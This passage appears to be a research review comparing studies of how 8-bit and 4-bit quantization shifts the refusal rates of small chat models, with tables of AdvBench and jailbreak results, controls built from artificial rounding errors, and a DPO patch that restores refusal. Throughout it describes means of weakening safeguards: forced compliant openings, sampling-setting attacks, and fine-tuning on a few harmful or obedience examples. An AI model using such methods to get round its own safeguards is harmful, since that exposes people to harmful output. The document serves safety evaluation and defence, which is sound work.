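If replies depend on the batch, SmolLM2-1.7B's extra refusals might have been due to the order of the prompts. Abbas and colleagues generated its AdvBench replies again in batches of eight, once with the prompts in their original order and once with them shuffled.

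At full precision, 92% of the replies were identical in the original and shuffled orders, and one label changed. At 8 bits, only 4% were identical and 35 labels changed. Fifteen prompts led to a refusal only in the original order, and 20 only in the shuffled one. Because these changes mostly cancelled out, the refusal rate rose by similar amounts from full precision to 8 bits, 9.2 points in the original order and 10.0 in the shuffled one. Chance would produce either rise less than once in a thousand tests.

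Gemma-3-1B's labels were even less stable. Shuffling changed 50 of them at 8 bits and 7 at full precision, but the model's refusal rate did not differ significantly between the two bit widths in either order. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused nearly every request, so its labels could hardly change, but its wording did. At 8 bits, 81% of its replies were the same in both orders, compared with 99% at full precision.

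The shuffling test rules out batch order as the source of SmolLM2-1.7B's extra refusals, but it doesn't show whether they come from the rounded weights or the rounded activations. Two results give some reason to suspect the activations. When the researchers rounded this model's outlier activations too, 17.2% of its HaluEval choices differed from those at full precision, up from 4.8% under normal settings. The model also refused less often than the original with NF4, which rounds the weights more coarsely and leaves the activations alone. Neither result settles the question, because HaluEval doesn't measure refusal and NF4 rounds to differently spaced values. An 8-bit copy of SmolLM2-1.7B with only its weights rounded would be a better test.

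Abbas and colleagues recommend running every version of a model on one prompt at a time, as a phone or laptop usually would, or at least using the same batches and padding for every version.

### No significant change, or equivalent?

A non-significant difference in refusal rate doesn't establish that an 8-bit model is equivalent to its original. Under Kaya's standard, the two are equivalent only if the whole 90% interval for the shift in refusal rate lies within 5 points of zero.

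Kaya's published figures are enough to calculate approximate 90% intervals for the 8-bit copies. The intervals for the forced start come from the shift and the share of changed labels, and those for the jailbreak prompts come from the published 95% intervals.

| 8-bit copy | Test | Shift in harmful or compliant replies | Approximate 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Forced start | +0.7 | −1.4 to +2.9 |
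| Llama-3.2-3B | Forced start | −1.2 | −3.5 to +1.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Forced start | −1.2 | −2.4 to 0.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Jailbreak prompts | −1.3 | −3.3 to +0.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Q8_0 | Jailbreak prompts | −2.8 | −4.6 to −0.9 |

All five meet the 5-point standard, as far as the judge's labels can be trusted. The Q8_0 file's interval excludes zero, so its compliance rate may really have changed, but probably by less than 5 points. None of the five would meet a 2-point standard.

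Kadadekar's results support only the weaker claim that the observed changes were small. The paper treats small bands as practical tolerances and does not formally test each build for equivalence. A 2.6-point change on a couple of hundred prompts, reported without a confidence interval, could reflect a true change of several points.

Abbas and colleagues found no significant change in refusal in seven models, but they did not test whether refusal was equivalent. Because they corrected for testing eight models, a modest shift would be hard to detect. If a tenth of a model's 520 labels changed, its refusal rate could move by nearly 4 points without the change being statistically significant.

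## Do 4-bit models refuse as often as the originals?

Many 4-bit models refuse about as often as their originals, but some refuse far less often. Published changes in refusal rate range from a slight rise to a drop of 68 percentage points. Abbas and colleagues found significant losses in half of the small models they tested. *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) reports no loss of safety in seven of nine models. Kadadekar found almost no change with one 4-bit format and heavy losses with two others. Those heavy losses are the hardest to interpret because the quantized models and their originals ran in different software.

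### Losses in four of eight small models

Using their corrected keyword list, Abbas and colleagues measured an average drop in refusals of 4.7 points at 4 bits, but the drop varied widely between models. With NF4, four of the eight models refused significantly fewer AdvBench requests, and none refused significantly more. SmolLM2-1.7B lost 18.5 points, SmolLM2-360M 9.8, Gemma-3-1B 6.2 and SmolLM2-135M 4.0. The other four changed by at most 1.2 points, two up and two down.

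WildGuard's labels and the keyword list showed refusals changing in the same direction in all eight models. WildGuard's labels also showed a significant rise in the number of harmful replies from the same four models, although the drop in refusals they showed for SmolLM2-135M was not significant.

The net losses understate how much some models changed. In SmolLM2-1.7B, 28.1% of the labels changed, which implies that the model lost about 121 refusals and gained 25. Gemma-3-1B lost about 62 and gained 30. SmolLM2-360M lost about 54 and gained 3, so its net loss is larger than Gemma's although fewer of its labels changed. Only four of Llama-3.2-1B's 520 labels changed.

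On XSTest's safe prompts, the average refusal rate rose by only half a point at 4 bits, to 19.1%, but four models changed significantly. The rate rose by 22.4 points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 5.2 in Llama-3.2-1B, and it fell by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7.2 in SmolLM2-360M. Three of these four models had looked stable on AdvBench's harmful requests.

### Quantization compared with sampling temperature

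Prasad and Pal tested nine chat models from six families at full precision, quantized to 8 bits with GPTQ, and quantized to 4 bits with AWQ. They ran each version at six sampling temperatures from 0 to 1. At temperature 0 a model always picks the most probable token, and at higher temperatures it picks other tokens more often. They collected about 322,000 replies, roughly 2,000 for each of 161 combinations of model, precision and temperature. A panel of six judge models labelled the replies.

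At 4 bits, the share of harmful requests that succeeded stayed the same or fell in seven of the nine models. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, which had the weakest safety at full precision and where the share rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Prasad and Pal conclude that standard 4-bit and 8-bit builds can be reasonable for strongly aligned models.

The SmolLM models stand out in both studies. Three of the four significant losses that Abbas and colleagues found were in SmolLM2, the predecessor of SmolLM3. But a high refusal rate at full precision doesn't guarantee a small loss. Gemma-3-1B refused 90.8% of AdvBench requests before quantization and still lost 6.2 points.

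Prasad and Pal consider temperature a larger risk than quantization. In vulnerable models, their measure of unstable decisions reached 53.0% at temperature 1, even when average attack success changed only modestly.

Raising the temperature can make a model's decisions unstable without changing its average refusal rate. Suppose, as a simplification, that the first token decides whether the model refuses. For one request, the refusing token has a probability of 0.7 and the complying token 0.3. The model always refuses this request at temperature 0, but complies in three runs out of ten at temperature 1. For a second request the probabilities are reversed, so the model always complies at temperature 0 and refuses in three runs out of ten at temperature 1. The average refusal rate across the two requests is 50% at both temperatures, but a single run at temperature 1 no longer reliably shows what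 the model will do.

Quantization changes the probabilities themselves. If rounding lowers the refusing token's probability from 0.52 to 0.48, a model at temperature 0 switches from always refusing that request to never refusing it. At temperature 1, its refusal rate for the request falls by only 4 percentage points. This may be one reason why quantization and a higher temperature together usually did less damage in Prasad and Pal's experiment than the sum of their separate effects (their index of compounding ran from −0.195 to +0.045).

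*The Instability of Safety* (2025) also found a large effect from temperature. The flip rate of Llama 3.1 8B's replies rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. For a rough comparison, NF4 changed more than 23.6% of labels in only one of the eight small models, SmolLM2-1.7B. Compliance did not rise with the flip rate, and across the paper's four models it was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, possibly because the replies had become less coherent.

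Unlike Prasad and Pal, *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024) found that quantization affected safety more than sampling did. In its tests, which included random changes to the prompts, 4-bit weights tended to reduce safety, by 10.5% for Llama 3, while sampling rarely did. The studies differ partly because this one ranks effects on average safety, while Prasad and Pal warn about the stability of individual decisions. They still disagree about whether 4-bit quantization usually lowers average safety. Lowering the temperature doesn't always make a model safer, either. In one example from *Q-resafe* (2025), lowering it from 0.9 to 0.7 was enough to get past a refusal.

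### One stable format and two with heavy losses

Kadadekar tested Llama-3.2 (1 and 3 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (1.5 and 7 billion), Phi-2 and Mistral-7B. The study covers 51 combinations of model and format: 40 GGUF files (including six baselines), five AWQ builds and six GPTQ builds. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), a longer account of the same tests, gives the rates for individual models but has not been peer reviewed. It lists the refusal test for most builds as 100 AdvBench requests and 120 jailbreak prompts. It also confirms that the baseline for both 7-billion-parameter models was a Q8_0 file, not the original model.

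Kadadekar measured quality on 735 ordinary prompts per build, including summaries, questions and coding tasks. Some of the scores compare a reply with a reference text.

Q4_K_M preserved refusal well, according to the judge. The largest change in any model's judged refusal rate was a 2.7-point rise, in Phi-2, and no model's rate fell by more than about 1.4 points. Kadadekar rejected the Phi-2 file because of a change in its truthfulness score, not its refusal rate.

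All 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds refused less often than their baselines. In seven of them, refusal fell by 12 to 68 points while the main quality score stayed within 2 points of the baseline or improved. In the other four, all Qwen2.5 builds, refusal fell by 14 to 48 points and quality also fell somewhat. The refusal rate fell most in the GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B, from 93.6% to 25.5%.

The gap between the formats is large with either scoring method, but these results exaggerate it because the 2.7-point maximum comes from a judge and the losses of 12 to 68 points come from a keyword list. The Q4_K_M shifts run from −10.0 to +1.4 points when scored with the keyword list. The 10-point loss is in Llama-3.2-3B, which showed no change when scored by the judge. The AWQ and GPTQ losses in the four smaller models run from 16 to 44 points when scored by judges.

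Both instruments have problems. The keyword list has only about 15 patterns and found refusals in 3.2% of the Phi-2 GPTQ build's replies, while the judge found them in 41.9%. *Conclusive Report 134-137*, a synthesis from the same project, gives a kappa of 0.013 between automated classifiers and judges on AdvBench, barely better than chance.

The judge varied between builds. According to the list of runs from Banterhearts, Qwen2.5-7B judged the GGUF files of the two Llama models, while Gemma 3 12B judged their AWQ and GPTQ builds. The Qwen judge labelled every reply from Llama-3.2-3B a refusal at every GGUF bit width. A judge that lenient might miss a real loss, so the 10-point drop in keyword refusals at Q4_K_M may be partly real. Gemma judged all versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-2, and their AWQ and GPTQ builds still lost 16 to 30 points.

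### Could the software explain the losses?

Kadadekar ran all the GGUF files, including the baselines, in Ollama, which is based on llama.cpp, but ran the AWQ and GPTQ builds in Transformers, with a separate package for each method. The refusal shifts for the AWQ and GPTQ builds therefore include any effect of changing the software.

The change could matter because of the chat template, the markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. Safety training normally uses requests in this format. Ollama adds the template by default, but a script that uses Transformers has to apply it explicitly. Without it, a model may treat a harmful request as text to continue instead of a message to answer, and may not refuse.

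Banterhearts' report says that the AWQ and GPTQ builds received the same "prompt templates" as the GGUF files, which could mean the chat template or only the wording of the tasks. The report's limitations cover hardware, default settings and single-turn prompts, but not the change of software.

Abbas and colleagues ran the original Llama-3.2-1B and its NF4 version in the same software and used the model's own chat template for both.

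| 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-1B | Study | Software for the baseline | Software for the build | Shift in refusal, by keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NF4 | Abbas and colleagues | Transformers | Transformers | −0.4 |
| Q4_K_M | Kadadekar | Ollama | Ollama | −3.2 |
| AWQ | Kadadekar | Ollama | Transformers | −61.8 |
| GPTQ | Kadadekar | Ollama | Transformers | −68.2 |

The two small shifts come from comparisons within one program, the two large ones from comparisons across two. Kadadekar's jailbreak prompts don't explain the difference, because a separate table in Banterhearts' report, apparently based on the 100 AdvBench requests alone, still has losses of 51 points for AWQ and 59 for GPTQ.

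The quality scores also suggest that something besides rounding changed. For Llama-3.2-1B, ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference text's wording a reply reproduces in order, rose by 25.8 points with AWQ and 27.3 with GPTQ. Rounding the weights would not normally improve a model that much. Different prompt formatting could have raised the scores. Banterhearts attributes the rise to models writing longer, more fluent text when they comply with harmful requests, but Kadadekar's paper lists only ordinary tasks as the source of the quality scores, so harmful compliance can't have raised them.

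In Qwen2.5-1.5B, another quality score, BERTScore, fell by 13.7 points with AWQ and 13.0 with GPTQ. The two methods round weights differently, yet they had almost the same effect on quality within each model, raising it in one and lowering it in the other. A shared cause such as the software would fit this pattern, but the methods also used the same bit width and group size.

At full precision, Phi-2's refusals most often opened with an apology. In the GPTQ build, the replies counted as refusals most often opened with "answer 1 research and identify", which looks more like a worksheet than a chat reply. Either a missing template or a badly damaged model could cause that.

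Kadadekar did load the original models in Transformers for some internal measurements. The direction in the activations associated with refusal hardly changed between each original and its AWQ and GPTQ builds, with a cosine similarity above 0.97 in every case (1 would mean an identical direction). The similarity was not noticeably lower for the builds whose refusal rates fell the most. Either this measurement doesn't detect the kind of damage that stops a model refusing, or rounding did less damage than the refusal rates suggest.

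Some evidence suggests that the builds themselves affect refusal rates. The AWQ build of Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 59.5% of requests and the GPTQ build refused 36.4%, and their 95% intervals don't overlap. Both ran in Transformers, so moving from Ollama to Transformers can't explain the difference between them. Refusal rates can also drop sharply at 4 bits without a change of software. Abbas and colleagues ran both versions of SmolLM2-1.7B in Transformers and still found the 18.5-point drop.

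AWQ itself probably doesn't usually destroy refusal. Prasad and Pal used it for all their 4-bit builds and found no rise in attack success in seven of nine models. AWQ could still affect refusal in particular models, or particular builds could be faulty.

The published results can't show how much of Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ losses came from quantization. Having Claude relabel the replies doesn't help, because a second judge reads the same replies and can't tell whether the prompts were formatted correctly. The internal measurements don't help either, because they don't measure whether the model's replies are refusals. The missing test is to run the 16-bit Llama-3.2-1B in the same Transformers script as its AWQ build. If it refuses about 94% of the requests, as it did in Ollama, then quantization caused the loss, but if it refuses about 30%, the script did.

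### The size of a typical shift

The table shows changes in refusal rate in percentage points, except for Prasad and Pal's results, which are for attack success. A negative change in refusal rate means fewer refusals. Where two judges are named, the first labelled the baseline and the second labelled the 4-bit build. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Study | Model | Method | Prompts | Shift by keywords | Shift by judge |
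|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbas and colleagues | SmolLM2-135M | NF4 | AdvBench | −4.0 | – |
| Abbas and colleagues | SmolLM2-360M | NF4 | AdvBench | −9.8 | – |
| Abbas and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B | NF4 | AdvBench | +1.0 | – |
| Abbas and colleagues | Gemma-3-1B | NF4 | AdvBench | −6.2 | – |
| Abbas and colleagues | TinyLlama-1.1B | NF4 | AdvBench | +1.2 | – |
| Abbas and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | NF4 | AdvBench | −0.4 | – |
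| Abbas and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | NF4 | AdvBench | −0.8 | – |
| Abbas and colleagues | SmolLM2-1.7B | NF4 | AdvBench | −18.5 | – |
| Kadadekar | Llama-3.2-1B | Q4_K_M | AdvBench, jailbreaks | −3.2 | −0.5 (Qwen) |
| Kadadekar | Llama-3.2-3B | Q4_K_M | AdvBench, jailbreaks | −10.0 | 0.0 (Qwen) |
| Kadadekar | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Q4_K_M | AdvBench, jailbreaks | −4.1 | −1.3 (Gemma) |
| Kadadekar | Phi-2 | Q4_K_M | AdvBench, jailbreaks | −3.6 | +2.7 (Gemma) |
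| Kadadekar | Mistral-7B | Q4_K_M | AdvBench, jailbreaks | −1.3 | +1.4 (Gemma) |
| Kadadekar | Qwen2.5-7B | Q4_K_M | AdvBench, jailbreaks | +1.4 | −0.3 (Gemma) |
| Kadadekar | Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | AdvBench, jailbreaks | −61.8 | −37.4 (Qwen, Gemma) |
| Kadadekar | Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | AdvBench, jailbreaks | −22.7 | −22.7 (Qwen, Gemma) |
| Kadadekar | Qwen2.5-1.5B | AWQ | AdvBench, jailbreaks | −24.5 | −16.4 (Gemma) |
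| Kadadekar | Mistral-7B | AWQ | AdvBench, jailbreaks | −15.9 | – |
| Kadadekar | Qwen2.5-7B | AWQ | AdvBench, jailbreaks | −14 | – |
| Kadadekar | Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | AdvBench, jailbreaks | −68.2 | −44.3 (Qwen, Gemma) |
| Kadadekar | Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | AdvBench, jailbreaks | −20.9 | −21.8 (Qwen, Gemma) |
| Kadadekar | Qwen2.5-1.5B | GPTQ | AdvBench, jailbreaks | −47.7 | −29.5 (Gemma) |
| Kadadekar | Phi-2 | GPTQ | AdvBench, jailbreaks | −55.5 | −28.1 (Gemma) |
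| Kadadekar | Mistral-7B | GPTQ | AdvBench, jailbreaks | −12.3 | – |
| Kadadekar | Qwen2.5-7B | GPTQ | AdvBench, jailbreaks | −19 | – |
| Prasad and Pal | SmolLM3-3B | AWQ | Harmful requests | – | Attack success +17.5 (six judges) |
| Prasad and Pal | Seven other models | AWQ | Harmful requests | – | Attack success unchanged or lower (six judges) |

Fourteen of the keyword shifts, those for NF4 and Q4_K_M, compare models that ran in the same software. Their median is a loss of 3.4 points, and ten are smaller than 5 points in either direction. They range from a loss of 18.5 points to a gain of 1.4. Adding the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds moves the median to a loss of 10.0 points and the largest loss to 68.2, so the estimate of a typical shift depends heavily on whether those 11 results are sound.

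Even the smaller median loss, 3.4 points, can matter in use. If a model refuses 95 of every 100 harmful requests, that loss raises the number it doesn't refuse from 5 to more than 8. All the models named in the table have fewer than eight billion parameters, and Kadadekar warns against applying the study's results to much larger ones.

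## Why do 4-bit copies of the same model differ?

Bit width limits how far rounding can move a weight, but it doesn't determine the direction. One 4-bit method may round a weight of 0.55 up to 0.60, while another with different allowed values rounds it down to 0.50. Rounding makes billions of these small changes, and two 4-bit copies of the same model can have almost unrelated errors.

Kaya tested whether refusal depends on the pattern of those moves or only on their overall size. If only the size matters, refusal should shift in the same direction in every 4-bit build of a model, and studies would disagree because they tested different models. If the pattern matters, refusal can shift in opposite directions in two builds of the same model.

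### Two shifts with opposite signs

The experiment used Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. The main 4-bit build of each used plain round-to-nearest quantization with groups of 64 weights, the default in mlx-lm, a toolkit for running language models on Apple computers. Each build was tested on 562 harmful requests with the same forced start as the 8-bit builds. The eight supplied tokens came from a copy of the original model with its refusal removed, and they were the same for every build of a model. Each build was also tested with a free start, in which it received jailbreak prompts and wrote the whole reply itself.

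Kaya wrote down each main test and the rules for interpreting it before collecting its data. The plan is a series of dated entries in a private repository, not a public registry, so outsiders have to ask to see its history.

On the 200 development prompts for the free start, compliance was 14.5 points lower in Llama-3.2-3B's 4-bit build than in the original, and 10.0 points higher in Qwen3-4B's. On the 400 new prompts of the main test, compliance was 45.0% for the original Llama and 34.8% for its 4-bit build. Chance alone would produce a drop this large in fewer than one in a million tests. Qwen3-4B's increase was smaller on these prompts, at 3.8 points, and was not significant after correction.

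The table gives the shift from the original to the 4-bit build in percentage points. A positive shift means more harmful or compliant replies.

| Model | Forced start, judge | Forced start, human labels | Free start, judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +6.2 | +19.4 | −2.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 | +0.7 | −10.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.6 | −4.0 | +3.8 |

Only two of these shifts are significant, and they go in opposite directions. Qwen2.5-3B continued harmful replies more often, and Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer jailbreak prompts. Both shifts also appear with Llama Guard, the second judge, at +11.0 and −7.2 points.

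The human labels are better evidence for the direction of Qwen2.5-3B's shift than for its size. Kaya labelled the replies blind, in side-by-side pairs, and the sample for this model included all 101 pairs in which the judge had given the two replies different labels. Kaya found only the 4-bit reply harmful in 34 of these pairs and only the original model's reply harmful in 9. That difference of 25 prompts accounts for 4.4 of the 19.4 points. The other 15 points come from 50 pairs sampled from the much larger number in which the judge had given both replies the same label. In the largest group, where the judge found neither reply harmful, each sampled pair represents nearly 16 prompts, so a few labels change the estimate a lot.

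Both shifts also depend on how the reply begins. Supplying "Sure, here is" instead of the stronger eight-token opening reduced Qwen2.5-3B's shift to 4.3 points, which was not significant after correction. With no opening supplied, the model's harmful replies to the same requests rose from 1.6% to 4.3%. When Kaya supplied "Sure, here is" on the jailbreak prompts, Llama-3.2-3B's 10.3-point drop shrank to 1.3 points, so its extra refusals seem to arise when the model generates its first words. They don't show that the build became better at recognising harm, because it also refused more harmless requests written like jailbreaks.

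### Building a fake rounding error

Kaya made models whose errors were the same size as the 4-bit rounding error E but had different patterns, to separate the effect of the pattern from that of the size. Kaya built each model by adding an altered copy of E to the original model, and ran it at 16 bits.

The table shows the changes to a made-up group of four weights on the 4-bit grid from −1 to 1. Each number is the amount added to the weight at the top of its column.

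| Version | 0.55 | −0.23 | 0.08 | −0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real rounding error | +0.050 | +0.030 | −0.013 | −0.023 |
| Sign reversed | −0.050 | −0.030 | +0.013 | +0.023 |
| Shuffled | −0.013 | +0.050 | −0.023 | +0.030 |
| Gaussian noise | −0.020 | +0.045 | +0.038 | −0.016 |
| Half size | +0.025 | +0.015 | −0.007 | −0.012 |
| Double size | +0.100 | +0.060 | −0.027 | −0.047 |

The first four rows have the same overall size, 0.064, measured as the square root of the summed squares. In the experiment, Kaya shuffled the errors within each group of 64 weights, so every group kept the same set of errors. The Gaussian noise matched the size of the error in each row of the matrix but not in each group. Kaya made three shuffled and three Gaussian versions of each of the two models with a significant shift.

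To check the method, one more version added the real error, unaltered, to the 16-bit weights, which should make it behave like the 4-bit build. Its first token matched the 4-bit build's on 100.0% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 99.5% for Llama-3.2-3B, and it reproduced both shifts to within 1.4 points.

| Version | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Actual 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
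| Real error, run at 16 bits | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Sign reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled, three versions | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian noise, three versions | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half size | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double size | +10.7 | −17.8 |

If any disturbance of this size made Qwen2.5-3B more compliant, its six random versions should also have become more compliant. Their compliance changed by an average of +0.4 points, with an interval from −2.1 to 2.8, and the real build's change was 5.8 points above that average. Llama-3.2-3B's six random versions averaged −1.1 points, and its real build was 9.1 points below that average. Under the registered rule, both shifts count as specific to the rounding error.

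Reversing the sign of the error gives a second argument, because a model that shifts only because its weights were disturbed should shift the same way whether they move by E or by −E. Neither reversed version differed significantly from its original, but both differed clearly from the real build. Half the difference between the real and reversed shifts measures the part that reverses with the error. It is (−10.3 − 3.7) / 2, or −7.0 points, for Llama-3.2-3B and +4.6 points for Qwen2.5-3B, and both intervals exclude zero. Half their sum measures the part that stays the same. For Llama-3.2-3B that is −3.3 points, with an interval from −6.6 to 0.0, so up to a third of its shift may be a general reaction to having its weights disturbed.

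General damage, measured as lost log-likelihood, doesn't explain the direction of the shifts. The reversed version of Qwen2.5-3B lost 0.131 per token and the real build lost 0.144, but their shifts had opposite signs.

The half-size and double-size versions show that, for a fixed pattern, the shift grew almost linearly with the size of the error in both models. The half-size error lowered Llama-3.2-3B's compliance by 5.8 points but changed its log-likelihood by only 0.005 per token. A developer who checked only how well that model predicts text would probably miss the drop in compliance.

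### How much can six random versions show?

Six random versions are a small sample, and those of Llama-3.2-3B vary widely. Their shifts have a standard deviation of about 5 points, partly because the number of prompts is limited. The real build of Llama-3.2-3B lies about 1.8 standard deviations from the average of its random versions, and the real build of Qwen2.5-3B lies about 2.8 from the average of its own. The published intervals for these averages account for the choice of prompts but not the choice of random versions. A random error might therefore occasionally lower Llama-3.2-3B's compliance by 10 points.

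This possibility weakens the claim that quantization error is special, but the size of the error still isn't all that matters, because errors of equal size changed Llama-3.2-3B's results by anywhere from −7.3 to +6.5 points.

The registered rule pooled the shuffled and Gaussian versions, which hid a difference between them for Llama-3.2-3B. The shuffled versions averaged −4.8 points, nearly half the real shift, while the Gaussian ones averaged +2.5. Shuffling keeps the larger errors in the same groups of weights, unlike Gaussian noise. Part of this model's shift may therefore depend on which groups have large errors, regardless of each error's direction, but three versions of each kind are too few to tell.

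The controls also treat the error as a whole, so they can't show which layers matter. They cover only two models, each in one test.

### Other 4-bit methods on the same models

Other quantization methods produce real rounding errors with different patterns. Kaya ran several of these methods on the same models and prompts. A dash marks a missing figure.

| 4-bit build | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
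|---|---|---|---|
| Round-to-nearest, groups of 64 | 4.50 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Round-to-nearest, groups of 32 | 5.00 | +4.1 | – |
| Mixed 4 and 6 bits | 4.77 | +8.0 | – |
| AWQ | 4.50 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.50 | Build failed | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.00 | −1.2 | +2.5 |

No method was safest for both models. AWQ reproduced the shift in Qwen2.5-3B but not in Llama-3.2-3B. MXFP4, the floating-point format, barely changed Qwen2.5-3B's compliance rate and lowered Llama-3.2-3B's more than any other build did. It also lost the most log-likelihood in every model, so ranking the builds by general damage doesn't rank them by compliance either.

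Q4_K_M did not significantly shift Qwen2.5-3B or Llama-3.2-3B. Its extra storage can't be the whole reason, because round-to-nearest with groups of 32 also uses 5.00 bits per weight and still shifted Qwen2.5-3B. Q4_K_M did change the labels on 15.8% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies and 11.5% of Llama-3.2-3B's, about equally in both directions. Kaya compared these builds with 16-bit originals in the same program, llama.cpp, so a change of software can't account for the result. Both builds were made without an importance matrix, and a Q4_K_M file made with one could behave differently.

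Kaya compared the GPTQ and MXFP4 errors with the round-to-nearest error, matrix by matrix. The typical cosine was about 0.3 for GPTQ and about 0.1 for MXFP4, where 0 would mean unrelated patterns. All three errors were similar in size, at 9% to 12% of the weights. The cosine doesn't predict the shift in refusal. MXFP4's error resembled the round-to-nearest error much less than GPTQ's did, but it lowered Llama-3.2-3B's compliance three times as much.

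Some builds differ because they are faulty. The GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-3B lost 9.3 in log-likelihood per token, compared with 0.08 for AWQ, and Kaya excluded it. Storing some layers at 6 bits didn't fix it. The MXFP4 build of the same model failed to end 10.5% of its replies to harmless prompts and went on to invent the user's next message. No other build in that check did this.

Kadadekar found losses of more than 20 points in AWQ and GPTQ builds of Llama-3.2-3B, but Kaya's AWQ build of the same model complied about as often as the original, and Kaya's GPTQ build complied less often. Neither method, then, necessarily makes this model refuse less. Kadadekar's losses may still be real, because the two studies used different prompts and conversion tools.

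Model size and the type of quantization method may also matter. Kharinaev and colleagues audited 66 quantized models and found no method consistently safest, but they reported that larger models behaved more alike across methods than smaller ones. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) summarises that finding and compares static methods with dynamic ones, which set part of the scaling while the model runs. Both types lowered safety, but the dynamic methods were more stable. The safety tests also covered Korean and Arabic, and losses were larger in languages other than English.

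### When quantization includes training

Some methods train the model as part of quantizing it, and the training data can affect refusal more than the bit width does. *Q-resafe* tested three such methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct, at 8 and 4 bits. AQLM quantizes the model first and then fine-tunes it. LLM-QAT trains all the weights while simulating the rounding. QLoRA keeps the quantized weights fixed and trains a small set of added weights.

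The researchers gave each method three kinds of data. The harmless data came from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. The directly harmful data was ten AdvBench instructions with replies that carried them out. The indirectly harmful data was ten examples that contained no toxic content but taught the model to be an absolutely obedient agent. They then measured attack success, the share of harmful AdvBench requests that the model fulfilled. For models trained on the obedience examples, the test also included an instruction to obey without question.

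The original Llama-2-7B-Chat had an attack success rate of 0.3%. The table gives the rates after quantization, except in the last row, which is for the 16-bit model after the same kind of training.

| Method | Bit width | Harmless data | Indirectly harmful data | Directly harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQLM | 8 | 17.1% | 73.3% | 75.3% |
| AQLM | 4 | 18.5% | 75.5% | 77.4% |
| LLM-QAT | 8 | 15.1% | 76.1% | 65.4% |
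| LLM-QAT | 4 | 16.9% | 82.9% | 71.2% |
| QLoRA | 8 | 41.7% | 76.7% | 83.2% |
| QLoRA | 4 | 42.3% | 83.4% | 85.3% |
| Training only | 16 | – | 68.2% | 50.0% |

At 4 bits, replacing harmless data with harmful data raised attack success by 41 to 66 points, and changing the method made a difference of up to 25 points with harmless data. Going from 8 bits to 4 raised attack success by less than 2 points with harmless data and by at most 7 with harmful data. Gemma-7B-Instruct followed the same broad pattern. Its rate rose from 9.2% to between 21% and 39% at 4 bits with harmless data, and to between 53% and 70% with harmful data.

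Fine-tuning on harmful data does much of its damage even without quantization. Ten directly harmful examples raised the 16-bit Llama model's rate from 0.3% to 50.0%, and a hundred raised it to 80.3%. After a hundred examples, the 4-bit AQLM model was at 81.9%, almost the same as the 16-bit model, while LLM-QAT and QLoRA were about 15 points higher. Fine-tuning on harmless conversations can also weaken refusal by itself, and the paper has no matching 16-bit result for harmless data, so the rises to between 17% and 42% can't be attributed to the lower bit width.

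These data sets are also used differently from the calibration data for AWQ or GPTQ, which the model never learns to imitate. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that harmful text would do similar damage in ordinary calibration.

*Q-resafe* tests AWQ copies of the Llama model with an attack that varies the sampling settings to find a harmful reply. The attack succeeds 42.4% of the time at 4 bits and 39.1% at 8 bits, compared with 25.1% on the original model. The paper's 0.3% figure for the original was measured without this attack, so it is not a fair baseline. The increases of 17 points at 4 bits and 14 at 8 bits are surprisingly close given how much coarser 4-bit rounding is, so something other than rounding may have raised both rates.

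An additional test with LLM.int8(), which involves no training, gave an attack success rate of 19.2%. This conflicts with Abbas and colleagues, who used the same method on eight models and found no significant loss of refusal.

### Restoring refusal at 4 bits

*Q-resafe* tested whether a "safety patch" could restore refusals in a 4-bit model without adding bits, which would be impossible if 4 bits were too few to store the refusal behaviour. The original and quantized models reply to the same prompts, and direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the quantized model to make the original's replies more likely relative to its own. The patch changes only the weights that matter most for safety, by default the top 60%. It scores each weight by multiplying it by the gradient of the loss, which estimates how much the model's error would change if the weight were removed. It then converts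 the changes to the same low-bit format.

| 4-bit model | Llama-2-7B-Chat, attack success | Gemma-7B-Instruct, attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Original at 16 bits, for comparison | 0.3% | 9.2% |
| Unpatched, harmless data | 16.9% to 42.5% | 20.7% to 39.1% |
| Patched, harmless data | 1.8% | 10.1% |
| Unpatched, ten directly harmful examples | 71.2% to 85.3% | 52.9% to 61.3% |
| Patched, ten directly harmful examples | 13.5% | 10.4% |

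The patched 4-bit models came close to the originals after harmless data, and the patch removed most of the damage from harmful data. At 8 bits, the patched Llama model's rate was 1.6%, only 0.2 points lower than at 4 bits.

Further training on the original model's replies is what restores refusal, and selecting the important weights just saves time. Updating every weight gave an attack success rate of 1.6%, updating 60% of them gave 1.8%, and updating 20% gave 13.9%. Ordinary DPO, which doesn't select weights, brought LLM-QAT's rate down to 1.5% in 9.6 GPU hours, while the patch brought it down to 1.6% in 1.2 hours.

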